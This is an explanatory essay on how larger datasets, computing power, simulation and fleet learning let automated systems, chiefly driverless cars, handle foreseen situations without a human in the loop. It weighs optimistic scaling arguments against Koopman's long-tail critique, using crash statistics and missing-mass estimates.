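# Replacing the human in the loop for foreseen situations: what more data and computing power let automated systems anticipate

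## Foreseen situations, unforeseen situations and the human in the loop

A human in the loop is a person whose decision an automated system needs before it acts. Engineers have long relied on such people to handle the situations a machine's designers did not prepare it for. Larger datasets and more computing power let designers prepare a machine for far more situations than they could list by hand, which leaves less for people to do. How much less is disputed, as is whether the remaining situations are the easy ones or the hard ones. A traffic light that has lost power can illustrate nearly all the terms of this dispute.

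The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* has a simple rule for human drivers who reach a dead traffic signal. They must stop as if every direction had a stop sign, then proceed cautiously when it is safe. At a four-way stop, the first driver to arrive goes first, and if two arrive at the same time, the one on the right goes first. But the handbook also advises drivers never to assume that others will give way.

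### Who decides at the dead signal

Suppose a driverless car pulls up at a junction. If it waits there until a worker in a control room confirms that it may cross, the worker is in the loop. If it crosses by itself while the worker watches and can order it to stop, the worker is on the loop. If nobody is watching, people are out of the loop.

Much of this vocabulary comes from the debate about weapons. In 2012 Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, used it to classify robotic weapons by their degree of human control. The group treated an on-the-loop weapon as effectively out of the loop if supervision was very limited. The same reasoning applies to cars, since a worker who has to watch forty of them may have very little control over each one.

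Real services mix the arrangements. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company designed its driverless taxis to treat a dead traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car may occasionally request a "confirmation check" first, and these requests caused trouble in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. This is called remote assistance, because a person at a distance answers the system's question without driving the car. Passing the decision to that person is a handover. Fortune (2025) reported that makers generally program driverless cars to stop when unsure, so a car waiting for an answer may well be standing in the road.

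A situation is foreseen if the system has a prepared response to it. A programmer may have written that response, a model may have learned it from examples, or a computer may work it out on the spot. A situation is unforeseen if the system has no response prepared by its designers or learned from its training data. A dead traffic signal is foreseen, but the combination of a dead signal, a police officer waving one lane through, a hesitating cyclist and a fire engine approaching on the wrong side of the road might not be, even though each element is familiar.

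Designers can also limit what they have to foresee. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines the operational design domain as the set of operating conditions in which a driving system is meant to function, including places, weather, times of day and kinds of road. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that runs only inside a mapped-out area, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

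The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* says developers should show that a vehicle is safe within its defined operating conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by giving control back to a driver or by bringing itself to a low-risk condition such as a stop. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) adds that somebody has to enforce the limits of those conditions, and that with no driver aboard the job falls by default to the automated system. This is difficult because a car can end up outside its operating conditions without moving. For example, if they cover only junctions with working signals, a power cut can put the car outside them.

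### The four groups in ISO 21448

A car can cause harm even when nothing in it breaks. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards that come from faults, such as a failed component. ISO 21448, published as ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cars that work exactly as built but behave dangerously because of a gap in the specification or a limit in performance. ISO's 2021 draft of the standard gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification left them out. Such a gap does no harm until a particular circumstance, which the standard calls a triggering condition, exposes it.

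The standard sorts scenarios by whether the engineers have identified them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The grid here shows these categories with invented cases at the dead signal.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A quiet junction on a dry afternoon: the car stops, waits its turn and crosses. | A low sun behind the signal: engineers know that the cameras may misread it. |
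| **Unknown** | A herd of goats fills the junction: nobody planned for goats, but the car waits as it would for pedestrians. | Power returns to one street only: cross traffic has a green light, the car's own signal stays dark, and the car crosses expecting others to stop. |

"Known" in this grid differs slightly from "foreseen". The car had a usable response to the goats even though no engineer had listed them as a situation it might meet. Engineers may also know about the low sun without having a response that works.

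Birkemeyer and King (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, describe the goal as making the set of unknown and hazardous scenarios as small as possible. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes it more broadly as enlarging the safe areas and shrinking the unsafe ones while keeping the system reasonably available. Availability matters because a car that is never driven would have no unsafe scenarios.

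For known hazards, the standard's measures include modifying the system, restricting its function and handing over authority. At the junction with the low sun, that could mean a better camera, a route that avoids the place at sunset, or a call to a person. To find hazards nobody has identified, testers have to drive long distances, vary the conditions in a simulator at random, and monitor cars after release. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, note that the case for low risk here has to rest on statistics, since nobody can inspect a scenario that nobody has thought of. Finding the half-dead signal on a test drive only moves the scenario from unknown to known, and a repair must still follow.

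There are many unknown scenarios because familiar factors can combine in so many ways. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) explains that an unknown scenario may contain a factor nobody considered, or just a new combination of familiar ones, such as heavy rain, glare and a car cutting in. Ten factors that are each either present or absent make 1,024 combinations, and thirty make more than a billion.

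Most of those combinations are harmless or hardly ever happen, so the size of a group in the grid is a poor measure of danger. Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the areas represent numbers of scenarios. Risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how bad the resulting harm is. An engineer could therefore remove a thousand entries from the unsafe side and barely reduce the risk.

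### Three ways to prepare a machine

In most industries, the oldest way to give a machine a response is for a person to write a rule, such as "If the signal shows no light, treat the junction as a four-way stop." The great advantage of such a rule is that anyone can read it, but a signal can appear dark when a four-way stop is the wrong response. A truck may be hiding the lamp, or one bulb may have failed while the rest of the junction works normally. Somebody has to think of each exception and write it in.

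Alternatively, a model can learn from examples. Developers collect recordings of drivers at dead signals, each pairing what the driver could see with what the driver did. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the gap between the model's output and the recorded behaviour. If enough recordings contain hidden lamps, the model may learn the exception for them without anyone writing it down.

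A system can also work out its response when the situation arises, by search or simulation. At the junction it generates candidate moves (wait, creep forward, go), predicts how the other cars would react to each, scores the outcomes and takes the best move. Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, traces this method back to the game-playing programs of the late 1950s and 1960s. The method suits games because their rules specify exactly what each move leads to. Traffic rules don't determine exactly how other drivers will react, so the system needs a predictive model of them, which somebody must write or a training program must learn.

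More data mainly lets a model learn more, but it also improves the predictions that a search relies on. More computing power lets a search examine more moves and look further ahead, and it lets developers train larger models on the data they have. Neither helps much with rules that people write by hand, which are limited by how much attention experts can give them.

### Where hand-written foresight reached its limit

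The expert systems of the 1980s, the main test of written rules, stored specialists' knowledge as if-then statements and drew conclusions by chaining them together. When the rules were right, the results could be very good. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits these programs with an advantage that later systems lost. If the encoded facts and rules were correct and the inference was sound, expert systems did not make things up, and a user could trace each conclusion to its source.

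McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, examined MYCIN, one of the best-known expert systems, which advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. Used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as specialists. But MYCIN was completed before researchers understood the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, and it replied "unrecognized response" when a user entered an unfamiliar bacterium. Worse, it would recommend only two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline for a patient with cholera. This would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die first.

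A physician who sees "Unrecognized response" at least knows to take over the case. The cholera advice looked like any other advice, so only a physician who already knew that the diarrhoea needed treatment would notice what was missing. McCarthy called such programs brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limits.

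Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, used a single rule to show why adding rules, the obvious cure, was so laborious. The rule was that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have this symptom?" and the patient says yes, the system should conclude that the patient has the symptom. But the patient may have misunderstood the question, lied about illegal drugs or remembered wrongly, or the doctor may have misheard. They wrote that one can always go a level deeper and find further exceptions, each on the whole less likely than those before. Their own solution was Cyc, a project to write down enough general knowledge of the world for a computer to work out the exceptions for itself. Nearly four decades later, Dhar judged that Cyc had not worked as its designers had hoped, because people rely on too much knowledge that they never state.

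That unstated knowledge was the main difficulty, more than any shortage of programmers. Experts often could not explain how they reached their judgements, and when they could, turning the explanation into consistent rules might take years. Researchers called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Learning from data offered a way round it, because a physician who cannot explain how she makes a diagnosis can still supply thousands of diagnosed cases for a system to learn from.

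*Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) found that systems trained on very large amounts of data still showed the same brittleness just outside their expertise. The paper predates the large general-purpose models of the following years, and how far its finding still applies is now disputed.

### What learning from examples depends on

Training data are the examples from which a model learns, and they always cover some situations better than others. Ordinary green lights fill the recordings, while dead signals are scarce and half-dead ones scarcer still. The long tail is the name for the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together not negligible. Imagine 10,000 kinds of odd event, each of which a car meets once in ten million miles. Any one of them looks ignorable. Together they turn up about once every thousand miles, and a fleet that drives a million miles a day meets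 about a thousand of them daily. (The chance that the next situation is of a kind not yet in the data has its own name in statistics, the missing mass.)

Distribution shift is a different problem, in which the situations a system meets in use differ from those in its training data, though they need not be rare. Dhar gives the example of a model trained to predict pneumonia in one hospital's patients, which may not work at a nearby hospital. For a driverless car, recordings from evenings when a single signal failed are a poor guide to an evening when a whole district loses power and every junction is jammed.

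The case for simply collecting more rests largely on scaling laws. A scaling law is a measured regularity in which error falls as a power of the amount of data, the size of the model or the computing power spent on training. With invented numbers, suppose that

error = 8% × (number of examples ÷ 1 million)^−0.3

The error is 8% with one million examples, about 4% with ten million, about 2% with 100 million and about 1% with a billion. Each tenfold increase in data halves the error, so going from 8% to 4% takes nine million new examples and going from 2% to 1% takes 900 million. These errors are also averages, and dead signals make up so small a share of driving that the average could fall a long way while performance at dead signals hardly changed.

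How developers measure the error matters too. In an open-loop test, they feed the model a recorded drive and compare its predictions with what the human driver did. Such tests cost little, but the recorded traffic can't respond to the model's choices. If the model would have crept into the junction a second early, the test registers only a small discrepancy, and the next frame is the same as it would have been anyway. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what happens next. If the car creeps forward, another driver may brake or speed up, and within a few seconds the scene may be one that no recording contains. Small errors can compound this way. Reichenbächer and colleagues describe a way to automatically convert recorded drives into scenarios for closed-loop simulation, though the results can be no more realistic than the simulated drivers.

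### Five views of what follows

People who accept these definitions still disagree about what follows from them. Some expect that more data and computing power will eventually cover nearly every situation a system meets. Others reply that new rare situations will keep appearing, however much data is collected. More recently, some have hoped that models able to reason will handle unforeseen situations as they arise. Researchers who study the people working alongside automated systems warn that automating the routine cases makes the human's remaining job harder. Some engineers would rather change the task than the machine, narrowing it until they can foresee the situations it contains.

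## The view that more data and computing power will cover nearly everything

Optimists about data attribute unforeseen situations to a temporary shortage of data. On their account, a driverless car mishandles a partly working traffic signal because its developers have not yet recorded or simulated enough signals like it. Because recording and simulation get cheaper every year, they argue, a human in the loop is needed only until developers have enough data.

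Much of the reasoning for this view comes from two essays on how researchers should spend their time. Neither discusses human supervisors, so applying them to the human in the loop requires a further inference.

### Memorising instead of theorising

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) told language technology researchers to stop looking for elegant theories and collect text. Pereira (2009) called data "the best ally we have" when he announced the article on Google's research blog. Their main example was a trillion-word collection that Google had released in 2006, with counts of word sequences up to five words long. The text came from unfiltered web pages and was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences. The Brown Corpus, an older standard collection, had a million words with hand-corrected grammatical labels. Halevy and colleagues thought the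 millionfold difference in size outweighed every flaw, because the larger collection "captures even very rare aspects of human behavior".

On this view, the long tail of rare cases is a reason to collect more data, though it is usually treated as a reason for pessimism. A program that drops rare phrases in favour of a general rule loses a large part of the language. Translation programs of the time therefore relied on huge tables of memorised phrases and used general rules only where they worked better, as with dates and numbers. By contrast, one project that encoded a chemistry textbook by hand cost $10,000 per page.

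Halevy and colleagues argued that for many tasks a billion or so examples amount to roughly "a closed set", because people care about only a finite number of distinctions, even though the number of possible sentences is infinite. They cited a photo-editing program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted object or person from a picture and fills the hole with pieces of other people's photographs. The program produced poor results when it had thousands of photographs to draw on, but did quite well with millions.

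Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew a similar lesson from seventy years of AI research: general methods that exploit computing power are ultimately the most effective, "and by a large margin". Sutton argues that researchers plan as if their computing power were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge almost the only way to improve a system. But the cost of computing keeps falling exponentially, so the assumption fails over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Hand-built knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off and the knowledge then hinders further progress. In 1997, a chess program using massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later.

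Halevy and colleagues hold that enough examples cover nearly all of a task, whereas Sutton considers the complexity of the outside world endless and wants systems "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". In his view, the designer never finishes the list of situations and relies on search and learning to keep extending it.

### More examples: a billion words of "then" and "than"

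*Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) describes the classic experiment on data size. Banko and Brill wanted to improve a grammar checker at Microsoft and could either design better algorithms or train existing ones on more text, so they tried more text first.

The task was to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "to", "two" and "too". Banko and Brill blanked out the word and had a program guess it from the words around it. The task suited the experiment unusually well because any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody had to label anything. They gathered a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, literature and other prose, a thousand times more than anyone had used for this problem. They trained four simple learning programs on growing portions of it and tested them on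 a million words from the Wall Street Journal, kept out of the training text.

Accuracy, averaged over ten sets of confusable words, rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in text and was still rising at a billion words. The practical advice that followed was to spend less on comparing algorithms and more on collecting data. Waymo and NVIDIA have since measured scaling curves for driving.

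Banko and Brill then asked what happens when there are no more correct answers to train on. They trained ten versions of one program on a million words, let them label new text, and kept only the cases on which all ten agreed. The accuracies for two pairs of words were:

| Training text | then / than | among / between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words with correct answers | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| The same, plus text up to 10 million words labelled by the programs | 96.2% | 83.4% |
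| The same, up to 100 million words | 97.2% | 82.7% |
| The same, up to 500 million words | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| 1 billion words with correct answers | 98.8% | 90.2% |

The programs' own labels helped a little at first and then made the results worse, probably because the cases on which all ten agreed were a biased sample of the language. Correct answers kept helping, but the gains required far more text. A thousand times more text removed about two thirds of the errors on "then" and "than", and a little under half of those on "among" and "between". For the second pair, each tenfold increase cut the errors by only about 19% on average.

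### More search: working out every position in advance

In some domains, a computer can prepare for every situation without any examples. Chess endgame tables do this for positions with few pieces left. A program lists every possible arrangement of, say, a king and rook against a king, marks the checkmates, and works backwards from them. It labels a position a win if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. The program repeats this step until no labels change, and the remaining positions are draws.

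Chess endgame tables now cover every position with seven or fewer pieces, including forced wins more than 500 moves long. A program that holds the tables can look up the answer in any of these positions, so it needs neither judgement nor a grandmaster's help.

Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta extended the idea to a whole game. In 2007, after a project that began in 1989, they announced that they had solved checkers, proving that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about 500 billion billion positions, too many to list. The team built tables for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached the tables. They could skip most positions because a proof needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. The proof therefore gives a player a perfect response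 to anything an opponent tries from the start of the game, but it doesn't evaluate every possible position.

Even a closed world can be too large to tabulate completely. Chess with all its pieces has roughly 10^44 positions, so the programs that beat every human player rely on good estimates instead of complete tables.

### The fleet loop

Driverless-car developers can't list every situation on the road in advance, but they can collect situations while the service is running. Suppose a car has to brake hard while crossing a junction where the traffic signal is only partly working. Developers can use hard braking, or a call to a remote worker, to pick out moments worth studying. Engineers then search the fleet's recordings for similar moments, because other cars may have crossed such junctions without incident. They work out what the car should have done, add the cases to the training data,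 retrain the model and check that it hasn't become worse at anything else. Every car then receives the update.

Engineers often call this cycle a data flywheel, a term that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026) applies to robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Its great advantage over human learning is the last step, which can change the behaviour of thousands of cars after one has a near miss. When a person narrowly avoids a crash, other drivers don't learn from it.

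A fleet also meets rare events far more often than any one driver. Somebody who drives 13,000 miles a year would need about 770 years to cover ten million miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, so an event that happens once in ten million miles would have come up about 27 times. Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco grew from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024, according to company figures cited in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). However, an event that happens once in a billion miles would have had only about a one in four chance of coming up even once in Waymo's driverless miles by the end of June 2026.

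Most of what a fleet records is uneventful, so choosing the right cases matters a great deal. Banko and Brill had also tested this on a small scale, by having ten programs vote on unlabelled sentences and sending the most disputed ones to be labelled. Choosing only those skewed the training data towards hard cases, so they drew half the batch at random. For the same amount of labelling, accuracy was higher when the programs had a larger pool of sentences to choose from, and a fleet's logs are a very large pool.

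The loop still needs somebody to supply the right answers. When a system learns to fill gaps in edited text, its guesses can be checked against the words that were removed, but a recording of a car braking at a junction doesn't show whether the car should have braked. When a remote worker resolves the case, the worker's decision can serve as the right answer, so each call for help produces training data that might prevent later calls.

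### Simulation and self-play

Developers can simulate rare events instead of waiting for them to happen. They can replay a recorded scene at a junction with the fire engine arriving earlier or the cyclist moving faster, as often as they like and without endangering anyone. Newer simulators generate the whole scene. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, which is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. The model produces camera and laser-sensor readings for scenes that a fleet has almost no chance of recording, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

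Self-play is an easy way to provide the other drivers in a simulation. Every simulated car runs a copy of the same program. The copies start out driving almost at random, so each has to cope with terrible drivers at first and with steadily better ones as training goes on. Without any human examples, self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go and chess.

Driving differs from chess because the aim is to get along with other people, and self-play may produce habits that work only among copies of the same program. A program told only to reach its destination safely might learn to drive on the wrong side of the road, as long as all the other copies do too. Developers have dealt with this by adding rewards for good road manners one at a time. An earlier system, GIGAFLOW, needed nine, each tuned separately.

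Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried a simpler remedy. They first trained a small imitation program, the anchor, on recordings of real driving. Then they trained the main program by self-play, with one point for reaching the destination and minus one for a collision or for leaving the road. They also penalised it for departing from what the anchor would do:

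training loss = self-play loss + λ × divergence from the anchor

The number λ sets the strength of the pull towards human habits. Training covered 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

The researchers then placed the program among recorded human traffic in 10,000 scenarios it had not seen, and counted how often it caused a collision. They compared it with SMART, a leading imitation program.

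| Human driving used | Imitation (SMART) | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 52 days | 1.6% | – |

Adding half an hour of human driving to self-play cut collisions to a third of the level with self-play alone, and to less than half the level with imitation of 52 days of recordings. The collisions were also milder. Without human data, 23% of them changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% for the anchored program. The anchored program kept longer gaps and gave way at junctions, while the program trained only by self-play rushed and squeezed through narrow openings.

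The result suggests that a program can learn from simulated experience to avoid collisions in a huge variety of circumstances, and needs only a little human data to learn which of the many workable driving styles people use. If that holds on real roads, developers need much less human driving data than imitation alone would require.

Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold. The people in the main test were recordings that couldn't react, and each scenario lasted nine seconds. On 200 especially difficult interactions, the collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. The half hour covers only the demonstrations, while the simulator's road layouts, starting positions and destinations also came from Waymo's recordings. The program received the positions of nearby vehicles directly from the simulator, so the study doesn't cover what can go wrong when a car has to find those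 vehicles with cameras.

### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence from real streets is Waymo's own comparison with human drivers. Over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, the company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. There were 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes, because a driverless car has much less control over an inattentive driver behind it than over how it enters an intersection.

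For this comparison, Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with the federal road safety agency, whoever was at fault. The human figure comes from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This last adjustment is the easiest to dispute, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be roughly three quarters lower.

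Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Companies must report even trivial bumps involving their driverless cars, so the researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%.

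Both comparisons favour Waymo, but they disagree, sometimes widely, about how often human drivers crash. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap. Most of it presumably comes from the choice of area, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised region and Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use. Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is 90% on its own benchmark. On Teoh and colleagues' figures, it is about 76% for injury crashes and 35% for all crashes that a person would have reported.

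Some of the difference in injuries is due to empty cars rather than safer driving, since 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody in them. The average human driver is also a lenient standard, because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". That seems right, and the difference is large enough that none of these corrections would eliminate it.

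It is less clear what Waymo's crash record implies about foresight. Its cars can ask remote workers for help, so the record reflects cars and people together, and crash rates don't measure how often a car needed help. A car that stops and waits for help can have an excellent crash record. Waymo expects its safety process to "yield similar safety impact results as Waymo expands into new areas", but Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to new locations or other companies. The cities in Waymo's comparison also get hardly any snow.

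### From closed worlds to open roads

Checkers has fixed rules and a clear result, and it is very easy to simulate, so more computing power is nearly enough. Choosing between easily confused words has no fixed rules, but every edited page supplies correct answers without extra labeling. Driving shares only some of these advantages. Developers can simulate merging traffic billions of times, and a collision is a clear failure. But if a police officer waves at two lanes of cars, the recording may not show which lane the officer meant, and a correct response doesn't establish whether the car understood the gesture or guessed.

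Supporters who extend the argument to open roads have to assume that the world changes slowly enough for the data to keep up. Halevy and colleagues themselves observed that people coin new words every day and change how they use old ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a closed set. Their photographic example also allowed more room for error than driving does, because a patch of sky borrowed from a stranger's picture only has to look plausible, and many different patches would do. At a partly working traffic signal, a plausible-looking move can cause a crash.

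Simulation assumes that the simulator contains whatever will matter. A generative simulator can put an elephant in the road if somebody thinks to request one, which makes it an excellent tool for dealing with what ISO 21448 would class as known hazards. Random variation and self-play can also find hazards that nobody thought of, but only those that can arise from the elements of the simulated world. For example, if the traffic signals at a simulated junction can only be all on or all off, no amount of computing power will produce a junction where only some of them work.

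Supporters can reply that human drivers also meet unforeseen situations and sometimes handle them badly. An automated system may drive better than the person it replaces without ever covering every situation, as long as it covers nearly all of them and stops safely in the rest. The evidence on crashes supports this claim for the streets where Waymo operates. Whether the system can also operate without a person on call to help it depends on how often it meets situations it doesn't cover.

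## The view that rare situations never run out

Driverless-car companies first expected that enough data would eventually capture every odd situation on the road. "A few tens of billions of dollars later", Philip Koopman writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, they have learned that there are too many to capture. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years.

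Koopman calls a situation an edge case if the training data contain few or no examples of it, whether or not people find it unusual. By that definition, a winter coat is an edge case for a car trained only in summer. Lottery tickets illustrate why more data may not help much. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably find no prize of $1 million or more, even though people play for those prizes. The odds of winning the top prize are about 1 in 292 million. Koopman estimates that a driver who bought three tickets for every mile driven would be about as likely to win it as to die in a crash.

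Many edge cases involve only familiar objects. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker flips the sign to "slow". Any good training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but the right response depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

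Koopman put the argument in statistical terms in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). If the long tail is heavy, meaning that rare kinds of events together make up a substantial share of all events, a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never produce an acceptably safe car. The search for unknown hazards under ISO 21448 has the same weakness. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that finding enough of them may be economically infeasible, even if all the evidence about known hazards looks good.

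Koopman asks developers to catch only enough edge cases that people would accept the remaining risk. He thinks reaching that point is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all.

### Estimating the chance of something new

In the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out a way to measure what a dataset lacks, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). They estimated the missing mass, which is the chance that the next observation is of a kind not yet in the data.

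Suppose a car has logged n odd events. Pick any one of them and imagine that it had come last. It would have been new to the car only if its kind appears nowhere else in the log. The share of events that would have been new is therefore the share whose kind appears exactly once:

missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ n

The same result follows from algebra. If kind j has probability p_j, the chance that it does not appear in n independent events is (1 − p_j)^n, so the expected missing mass is the sum of p_j(1 − p_j)^n over all kinds. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is the sum of n·p_j(1 − p_j)^(n−1). Dividing that by n gives the expected missing mass after n − 1 events, which in a long log is nearly the same as after n.

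As an invented example, suppose the log has 20 events: seven double-parked trucks, five people crossing against the signal, four sets of roadworks, two dead signals, one mattress and one loose horse. Two kinds of event appear only once, so the estimate is 2 ÷ 20, and about one in ten of the next odd events should be of a kind not yet in the log.

With only 20 events, this estimate is very rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n for n events, which means a typical error of up to 17 percentage points for 20 events but less than a tenth of a point for a million. A model may also need more than one example of a kind of event to learn it, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to include kinds that appear in the data too few times.

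### A hundred times the data

The missing mass shrinks at a rate that depends on how common the different kinds are. If the k-th most common kind has a probability proportional to 1/k², the constant must be about 0.61 for the probabilities to add up to 1. The most common kind then accounts for 61% of odd events, the tenth for 0.6% and the thousandth for about six in ten million.

After n events, the log probably includes every kind whose expected number of appearances, 0.61n/k², is greater than 1. Those are the kinds up to about k = 0.78√n. The kinds beyond any rank K have a total probability of about 0.61/K, because the sum of 1/k² beyond K is close to 1/K. Setting K to 0.78√n gives a missing mass of about 0.78/√n. (A more careful calculation, which allows for lucky sightings of rare kinds and unlucky misses of commoner ones, gives 0.69/√n.)

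A hundred times the data therefore cuts the rate of new kinds only tenfold. Now suppose that the fleet's daily mileage has also grown a hundredfold:

| | Small fleet | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Odd events on record | 1 million | 100 million |
| Odd events met per day | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Chance that an odd event is of a new kind | 0.07% | 0.007% |
| New kinds met per day | about 7 | about 70 |

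The large fleet drives a hundred times as many miles, and a passenger is ten times less likely to meet something new on any given mile. The company therefore has ten times as many new situations to deal with every day. If each one requires a call to a remote worker, the company must answer ten times as many calls.

Squair (2018), in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, credits Koopman with the general point that very rare events become visible when a company enlarges its fleet. The number of new rare events seen each day rises only while the fleet is growing fast enough. Once daily mileage levels off, it starts to fall, because the data keep accumulating.

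### Waymo's growth and its glitches

Waymo's recent history looks a lot like the larger fleet's. In August 2026, the New York Times reported that Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas, up from about 700 early in 2025. According to The Star's reprint, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, the company had issued three recalls for software problems since December, as many as in the previous 22 months.

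Recalls came nearly three times as often, while the fleet grew to more than five times its earlier size. Waymo's total driverless mileage also grew about fivefold between the end of 2024 and June 2026. From those figures, the 1/k² model predicts that new kinds of situation would turn up about two and a half times as often. The match is largely luck, since there were only six recalls and Waymo describes the recent ones as proactive.

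Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp told the newspaper that the rate of edge cases was falling as the company expanded. Koopman says that more cars driving more miles in more cities will encounter more edge cases. Both can be right, because Karp means the rate and Koopman means the total. Waymo makes the same distinction for crashes, warning that the number can rise with mileage while the rate per mile falls. So the company's cars could be getting safer per mile even as odd incidents appear in the news more often.

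Some of these incidents may have little to do with rarity. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the newspaper that tens of thousands of people converging on a festival is a normal weekend in a big city.

### Thinner and heavier tails

Traffic situations need not follow the 1/k² shape. If the probability of the k-th kind is proportional to 1/k^a, with a greater than 1, the missing mass falls roughly as 1/n^(1 − 1/a). When a is smaller, the tail is heavier and the missing mass falls more slowly.

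| Probability of the k-th commonest kind | Missing mass falls as | Cut in new kinds per mile from 100 times the data | New kinds per day if daily mileage also grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/k^1.5 | 1/n^(1/3) | 4.6-fold | 22 times as many |
| Proportional to 1/k² | 1/√n | 10-fold | 10 times as many |
| Proportional to 1/k³ | 1/n^(2/3) | 22-fold | 4.6 times as many |
| Half that of the kind before | 1/n | 100-fold | About the same |
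| Anything, but with a fixed list of kinds | Eventually faster than all of these | Eventually, no new kinds remain | Eventually none |

The last row is the closed set that Halevy and colleagues hoped for. In the first three rows, a growing fleet meets more new kinds of situation every day, however thin the tail. A company could tell which row comes closest by checking how the share of kinds seen exactly once changes as its logs get longer.

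### The miles needed to demonstrate safety

Safety is also hard to prove because the worst events are rare. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven.

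The simplest case is a perfect record. If a car's true death rate equalled the human one, its chance of driving n miles without a death would be (1 − 0.0000000109)^n, which falls to 5% at 275 million miles. A developer with that many miles and no deaths could therefore claim with 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Other claims need far more driving:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
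|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate (if there are no failures at all) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
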